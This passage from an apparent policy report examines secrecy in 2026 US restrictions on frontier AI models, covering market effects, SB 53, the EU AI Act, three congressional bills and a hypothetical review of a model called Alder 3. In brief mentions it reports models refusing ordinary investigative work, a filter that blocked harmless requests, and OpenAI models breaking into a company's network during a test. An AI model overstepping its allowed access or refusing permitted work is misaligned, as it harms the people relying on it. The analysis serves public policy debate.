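Developers clearly had unequal access to the framework, though access was not limited to the biggest companies. Some large developers learned about it early and could influence it. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted edits to a draft in late July. A White House official said the administration was engaging with "many more" companies. The Next Web says the White House largely left out smaller and open-source developers, although some smaller companies attended the August briefing. Both could be true, since the smaller companies at the briefing may still have been large for AI developers.

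Leaving open models out of the framework could make it harder or easier for their developers to compete. Some developers fear losing customers to reviewed closed models, but Nolan also reports the view that companies trying to catch up could benefit from fewer regulatory obstacles. She gives no example of a start-up that has lost a customer or delayed a product because it could not read the framework.

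Advance knowledge could still help a developer. Suppose two developers plan to release similar closed models in March. One attended the briefing, so it knows that officials want a nearly finished model and will limit employees' access to it during the review. It submits the model in February and gives its researchers other work. The second learns this only when it submits its model in March, and has to delay the launch by 30 days. If it spends $10 million a month and has six months of cash left, the delay uses up a sixth of that cash. The same delay would hardly matter to a company with billions in revenue.

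Few start-ups are in that position, because few have a closed model advanced enough to be covered. The indirect effects may be larger. For example, a bank might prefer a model that officials have reviewed, and a start-up whose model isn't covered by the framework would find it hard to explain why without a public definition to cite.

Secrecy may also keep developers away from the review. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that companies not briefed on the framework will decline to take part because they know too little about it. That would also hurt the government, which would see fewer models before release.

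Large developers would keep some of their advantage even if officials published the framework now, because publication would not undo the edits that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed. Officials could instead brief every developer privately, which would resolve most of the complaint about competition, according to The Next Web. But the public would still be unable to read the framework, and officials can't brief companies that have not been founded yet.

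Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the June order gave OpenAI an advantage by leaving GPT-5.5 on the market while Anthropic's models were unavailable. But OpenAI would have had the same advantage if Lutnick had published his letter and all his evidence on the first day.

Officials could help settle the question by publishing each year how many large and small developers took part, whether they had attended a briefing, and how long their reviews lasted. Longer reviews for unbriefed companies would support the critics, unless those companies' models were harder to test. If hardly any small developers had a qualifying model, the direct harm would be small.

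### Why Zhipu's shares rose

The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August argued that its unpredictable approach was helping Chinese AI companies. Their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), said that the share price of a Chinese laboratory under American trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the order against Anthropic. The senators did not name the laboratory, but the description fits Zhipu, which is listed in Hong Kong. By June 18, Zhipu's shares had risen 91 per cent since Anthropic withdrew its models, according to *Claude Fable5被禁引市场分化* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

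The senators' figure is therefore about right, but the order was not the only possible cause. Lutnick's letter arrived on a Friday evening in Washington, which was already Saturday in Hong Kong. By the time trading resumed there on Monday, June 15, investors had other news about Zhipu. Cailian Press' *Anthropic模型下线引爆AI替代潮，智谱盘中一度涨超13%* (2026) reports that the company announced a new open model, GLM-5.2, that day. Zhao's *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”* reports that the model scored 74.4 on one programming test, close to the 75.1 scored by Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On a harder test, it scored only half as much as Opus.

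J.P. Morgan also raised its target price for Zhipu's shares that Monday. It pointed out that Zhipu had doubled what it charged developers that year and was still gaining business, a trend that had begun before the order.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, is a rough comparison. Its shares should have risen too if investors had simply expected customers to abandon American models. Cailian Press' *大模型概念港股异动 Anthropic退场智谱接棒* (2026) reports that on Monday morning Zhipu was up 34 per cent while MiniMax was down 1 per cent. By Thursday MiniMax had gained 25 per cent, still far less than Zhipu. The gap suggests that much of Zhipu's rise came from news about Zhipu itself. But J.P. Morgan downgraded MiniMax on the same Monday, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the order contributed.

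Zhipu's shares were also rising rapidly over a longer period. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) describes a 2,000 per cent surge, to 21 times the starting price. Without the 91 per cent gain, the price would still have risen to about 11 times its starting level.

Secrecy is even harder to blame for the rise. Investors knew on Monday that Anthropic had withdrawn two models and that the government had ordered it to restrict them. If they had mainly been worried about the unpublished letter, its publication on Tuesday should have reversed some of the gain, but the shares were much higher by Thursday. This test is weak because other news was affecting the price and the government's evidence was still secret, but it doesn't support the senators' argument.

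A share price reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' past behavior, but it can still have practical consequences. Dina reports that Zhipu was considering a share sale worth billions of dollars. If its share price doubles, a company can raise the same amount by selling half as many shares, or sell the same number and raise twice as much to spend on computing power.

### Customers who hedge

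The senators warned that companies might hedge by adopting Chinese models if the government could suddenly cut off American ones. Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that the shutdown had raised doubts about the reliability of American AI. Zhao cites a Chinese brokerage, Orient Securities, which expected open models to gain customers because a company can run them on its own computers. Both reports are about losing access to a model, which worries customers whether or not the government explains its decision.

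Many companies choose Chinese models for other reasons. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that the main attractions are cost and the freedom to adapt a model to a particular task, though he thought the administration's unpredictability made the problem worse. The delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to Chinese open models because they are much cheaper. That split would make sense even if Washington published every rule.

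The senators also cited a company whose network was broken into by OpenAI's models during a test that went wrong. The company turned to a Chinese model after American models refused to help with parts of its investigation. The senators suggested that American developers might be making their models too cautious in response to an opaque government process. This is possible, since Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 also blocked more harmless requests. But the senators offered no evidence that government pressure caused the refusals in this case, and developers have their own reasons to stop models from helping hackers.

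Secrecy could still do some damage of its own. A Canadian software company that lost Fable 5 for 18 days would want a backup supplier no matter how well Lutnick had explained his order. But without a public standard, it can't judge whether OpenAI's or Google's models face the same risk. If the government had said which kinds of jailbreak justify a suspension, the company could have asked each supplier how its models performed against them. It might then have switched to another American model instead of a Chinese one.

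Publication might also frighten customers. A clear rule that foreigners lose access whenever a model shows a certain ability would give the Canadian company a stronger reason to leave than a vague fear does. But the rule would also give the company time to prepare, and customers of less capable models could stop worrying.

Chinese models carry political risks too. Bresnick said there was already talk in China of denying foreigners access to the most advanced ones. A company could keep using an open model it had already downloaded, but might not get the next version.

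Usage records could show how much of the hedging the shutdown caused. If customers who moved to Chinese models in June returned when Fable 5 came back on July 1, the interruption itself was probably the main cause. If they stayed away, interviews could show whether they feared another unexplained order or had found a cheaper product. Developers and cloud companies hold most of these records and could publish totals without naming customers.

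### Allied governments

The senators predicted that allies might question whether American systems would be available when needed, but they did not cite any government that had done so. Nolan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in July, after the June restrictions. The tests show that Britain kept cooperating on safety, but not that its ministries would rely on either model for essential work.

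Allies' contracts would be better evidence than their public statements, which may be diplomatic. If governments asked for the criteria behind American restrictions, or for advance notice of them, secrecy would be part of their concern. If they asked instead for copies of models to run on their own computers, they would be worried about American control itself, and publishing the rules would not reassure them.

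## What a published standard for frontier AI could contain

Laws in California and the European Union already make AI developers publish some of what they know about their models' dangers and let them keep the rest confidential. Neither law governs what American security officials disclose, but officials could use the same techniques. Congress is considering three bills that would set rules for restricting dangerous models.

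### Rules already in force

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, respond to the results and protect their models' weights. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

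A developer may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. For example, the developer could explain that it removed two pages because they list the questions in a test of biological-weapons knowledge. Readers would learn that the test exists, and an expert could object if the explanation made no sense.

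Developers send other information to the state in confidence, including reports of serious incidents. These reports may miss many incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws on frontier AI, unlike a federal draft, define a critical safety incident partly by actual harm, such as an injury. A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody had been hurt yet.

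This kind of law has spread partly because it is less controversial than the alternatives. After a fight over an earlier California bill, SB 1047, state legislators put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

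The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must assess and reduce the risks. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice give the European Commission's AI Office a full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. The office must protect confidential information in these documents. The developers publish summaries only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so a reluctant developer can publish very little. The summaries leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken the developers' safeguards.

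The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to commercial confidentiality. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. In the United States, outsiders don't know which models officials have classed as covered frontier models, or whether a developer can contest the label.

### Acting quickly in public

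BIS can already control a new product immediately without sending a private letter. Once the Departments of Defense and State agree, BIS publishes a rule adding the product to the 0Y521 series, a temporary part of its control list. Exporters then need a licence for every country except Canada. The control expires after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the product to a permanent entry.

BIS did this in January 2020 for software that helped users train a neural network to find objects, such as vehicles or houses, in satellite images. The rule took effect on the day BIS published it, and the public had 60 days to comment. The rule listed the features that brought a program under control, so a developer could compare its product with them. But a program had to have all of the listed features, so a developer could escape the control by removing one, much as Nvidia escaped the 2022 chip limits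 by slowing the A800's connections.

Mayer Brown suggests using the same series for AI models once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it. Every developer would then know which thresholds worry the government. Such a rule in June 2026 would have applied to any model with Fable 5's abilities, making it harder for officials to single out Anthropic. It would not have settled whether letting a foreigner query a model is an export, because the series only adds products to the list. Officials would also have needed a definition of the dangerous ability, which they may not have had on June 12.

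Officials could have prepared a standard in advance through ECRA's process for identifying emerging technologies, which includes public comment. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2025) lists the three factors they must consider: how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread. To publish an answer on the first factor, officials would have had to address Anthropic's main defence, that other models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws.

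Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that any future controls should be narrow. The article predates Mythos 5, so officials could reply that hacking abilities like that model's strengthen the case for controls. They would have to make that argument in public, where Anthropic's competitors and independent researchers could test it. The process is too slow for an emergency, but officials could complete it for a broad category, such as models that find and exploit unknown software flaws, before any particular model causes alarm.

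### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The bills differ over whether a developer needs permission before it releases a model, which affects how much harm secrecy can do.

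Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Under a licensing law, officials can block a model by not answering, so the developer needs a deadline for the decision and a written explanation of any refusal. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate risks, report them and ensure transparency.

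The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside the companies. Its sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from developers, along with an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They also promise due process, but their announcement does not describe an appeal. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

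The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised version in November. The original July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out in detail how an emergency order would work.

| Stage | What the Commerce Secretary must do | Who gets the reasons | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional order, up to 45 days | Decide provisionally that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer, and congressional committees within three days | Ask for a hearing within ten days, and get a decision within 30 days of asking |
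| Final order, 90 days | Make a written finding with facts and reasons | The developer, the committees and the public, with explained redactions | Sue in the federal district court in Washington, then appeal |
| Renewal, up to 90 days at a time | Make a new finding on current facts | The same as for a final order | Sue again |
| Withdrawal | Lift the order once its stated conditions are met | The developer, the committees and the public, with explained redactions | Apply for withdrawal, and get an answer within 14 days |

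An AI developer would have much stronger rights under this procedure than under an is-informed letter. A court could strike down a final order as arbitrary, which a court cannot do under ECRA. The order would also have to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order, and any correction that would remove the risk. Anthropic had to work out much of this information from phone calls in June.

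The public would gain less, because the Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order. If Lutnick had used this power in June, he could have restricted Fable 5 for 18 days and published only the decision to lift the restriction. If a provisional order expired after 45 days, the Secretary would not have to publish anything. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales without a judge considering whether officials had read the test results correctly.

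The July text also gives officials a reason to keep their test methods private. If the Secretary has published methods relevant to a danger, he must apply them before making a final finding and include the results in his reasons. The section does not require him to publish any methods, so he could avoid these requirements by publishing none.

The July text goes further than SB 53 on developers' own reports. A developer that blacks out part of its safety framework would have to send the government a full copy. The largest developers would also hire licensed private organisations to assess their safety practices at least every six months, and would publish redacted versions of the assessments. If the federal Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction went too far, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it. But the assessments the department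 received would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so a reporter could not sue under that Act to have a court check the redactions.

The thresholds would be public, but the July text lets the department raise them and not lower them. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and as training becomes more efficient, more dangerous models could fall below that threshold.

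Under the July bill, the emergency procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason, perhaps including an informal one. But the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It requires a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Officials who wanted to avoid the procedure could cite a different danger, such as foreign military intelligence using a model to spy. The Center for American Progress would close that gap by requiring disclosure and access to the courts whatever legal power officials use.

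The first version of the bill would also have stopped states from imposing their own transparency requirements on developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named SB 53 as one of the laws this provision targeted. Hashim and colleagues wrote that by December, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. California could therefore keep requiring published frameworks even if Congress chose a weaker standard.

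### One restriction from start to finish

The following hypothetical case combines these provisions with a stricter duty to publish than the July bill contains. The government has already published who must submit a model, what kinds of ability it tests for, how long a review lasts and how to appeal. A developer called Alder announces that its new model, Alder 3, will go on sale on May 1, and gives officials access to it on April 1.

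On April 20, a classified test shows that Alder 3 can take over a common type of industrial controller through a flaw that nobody knew about. Officials also have an intelligence report that a foreign group has opened accounts with Alder under false names and plans to use the model. The next day, they order Alder to offer the model only to approved partners.

They publish the order that day. It names Alder 3, cites the legal power, describes the danger as attacks on industrial equipment, and states that some of the evidence is classified. The order will expire on June 5, after 45 days, unless officials renew it. To get it lifted sooner, Alder must show in a second test that its safeguards block such attacks.

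Alder learns more in private. Officials show it the model's successful attack, but not the other test questions, and tell the controller's maker about the flaw. A lawyer with a security clearance reads the intelligence report on Alder's behalf. Within three days, the relevant congressional committees receive the order, the test results and the report.

Officials also want Alder to check its customers' identities more carefully. If they published that condition on the first day, the foreign group might guess that officials had found its accounts, so they tell only Alder and the committees until the company has closed them.

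Alder builds a filter, passes the second test on May 8 and finishes the identity checks. Officials lift the order on May 10 and the model goes on sale, nine days late. By May 21, 30 days after the order, they have published their reasons for lifting it, every promise Alder made in return, and the number of early partners in each industry. The controller's maker is still working on a repair, so the flaw stays secret.

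The repair is ready in August, and factories install it over the autumn. At the end of the year, officials publish the flaw, some retired test questions and statistics on their reviews. They reviewed 14 models, cleared 11 without conditions and two with conditions, and restricted one. They also report how long the reviews took and how often other agencies disagreed with the NSA director's judgement that a model was covered.

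| Item | Public on the first day | Added within 30 days | Added by year's end | Still secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Who must submit a model, the time limits and the order's legal basis | The identity checks required of Alder | Any changes to the criteria | Nothing |
| The test method | The kind of ability tested | A general description of the second test | Retired questions | Questions still in use |
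| The decision | The restriction and its expiry date | The withdrawal and Alder's promises | The results of any appeal | The partners' names |
| The reasons and evidence | The general danger, and the existence of classified evidence | Why the new safeguards were good enough | The flaw, now repaired | The intelligence report and its source |
| The overall statistics | Last year's figures | Nothing new | This year's figures | Details that would identify an unannounced model |

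The partners' names are confidential rather than classified, so officials could publish a partner's name with its consent. The intelligence report could stay classified for decades if the source remained at risk.

If Alder had not announced the model, naming the company on the first day would have revealed a commercial secret and shown thieves that the model was worth stealing. In that case, officials could have published the order without the company's name and added the name when the model went on sale. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, customers waiting for the May 1 launch might not have learned of the order until officials lifted it.

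De Mooy would limit reviewers to five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Each would need a written explanation based on published standards. Alder 3 went from limited deployment to release with conditions, so a later developer with a similar model could see why officials changed their decision.

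### Disputes over the timetable

The first-day notice could help attackers. A competitor's model that is already on sale may have the same ability as Alder 3, and hackers who read in the notice about attacks on industrial equipment would know what to try. This is a serious problem until officials have tested the competitor's model. Officials could at first describe the danger only as a cyber risk, then add the category once they had checked the other models. To prevent abuse, the standard could require them to get a judge's permission to withhold the category for more than a week.

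The appeal could also expose secrets. In a hearing under the July bill, the Secretary would have to give the developer all the information he relied on, and the clause makes no exception for classified evidence. To avoid disclosure, officials might not rely on their best intelligence or might not issue an order they thought necessary. Letting a cleared lawyer read the report, as in Alder's case, would reduce this problem, though intelligence agencies may not want to trust a lawyer the developer chose.

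Supporters of public standards have reason to distrust the redactions, because officials could justify every one by citing "national security." Under the July bill, the Secretary would redact his own orders, so a court or an inspector general would need the power to compare the public version with the full one. A useful explanation would identify the type of harm, for example by saying that a paragraph describes a flaw still under repair. Reviewers could then check later whether the paragraph still had to be secret.

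Officials could also avoid the timetable by asking a developer privately to delay. If they had asked Alder on April 21 to postpone its launch, and Alder had agreed, there would have been no order to publish. Congress could require officials to record such requests and treat any request that lasted more than a few days as a restriction. Some developers would oppose this, because they would rather accept a quiet delay than tell investors that their model had failed a test.

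People who reject the government's power over models would object to the timetable, because well-run reviews could make asking for permission seem normal. That risk is greater under the MONITOR Act than under an emergency power, which leaves developers free to release a model unless officials can justify stopping it. But officials may use an emergency power too late to stop an open model, which its developer can't recall once it's released.

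Finally, officials may not publish what they promise. The government published its charter for handling software flaws, then released only one of the public reports it owed by early 2025. De Mooy proposes that reviewers who fail to publish a report on time should have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and that repeated failures should end the programme unless Congress renews it. The threat of ending the programme would be a strong incentive, but carrying it out could leave the country without a review just as a dangerous model was about to go on sale. Congress could start with a milder penalty, such as withholding part of the reviewing office's budget until the report appeared.
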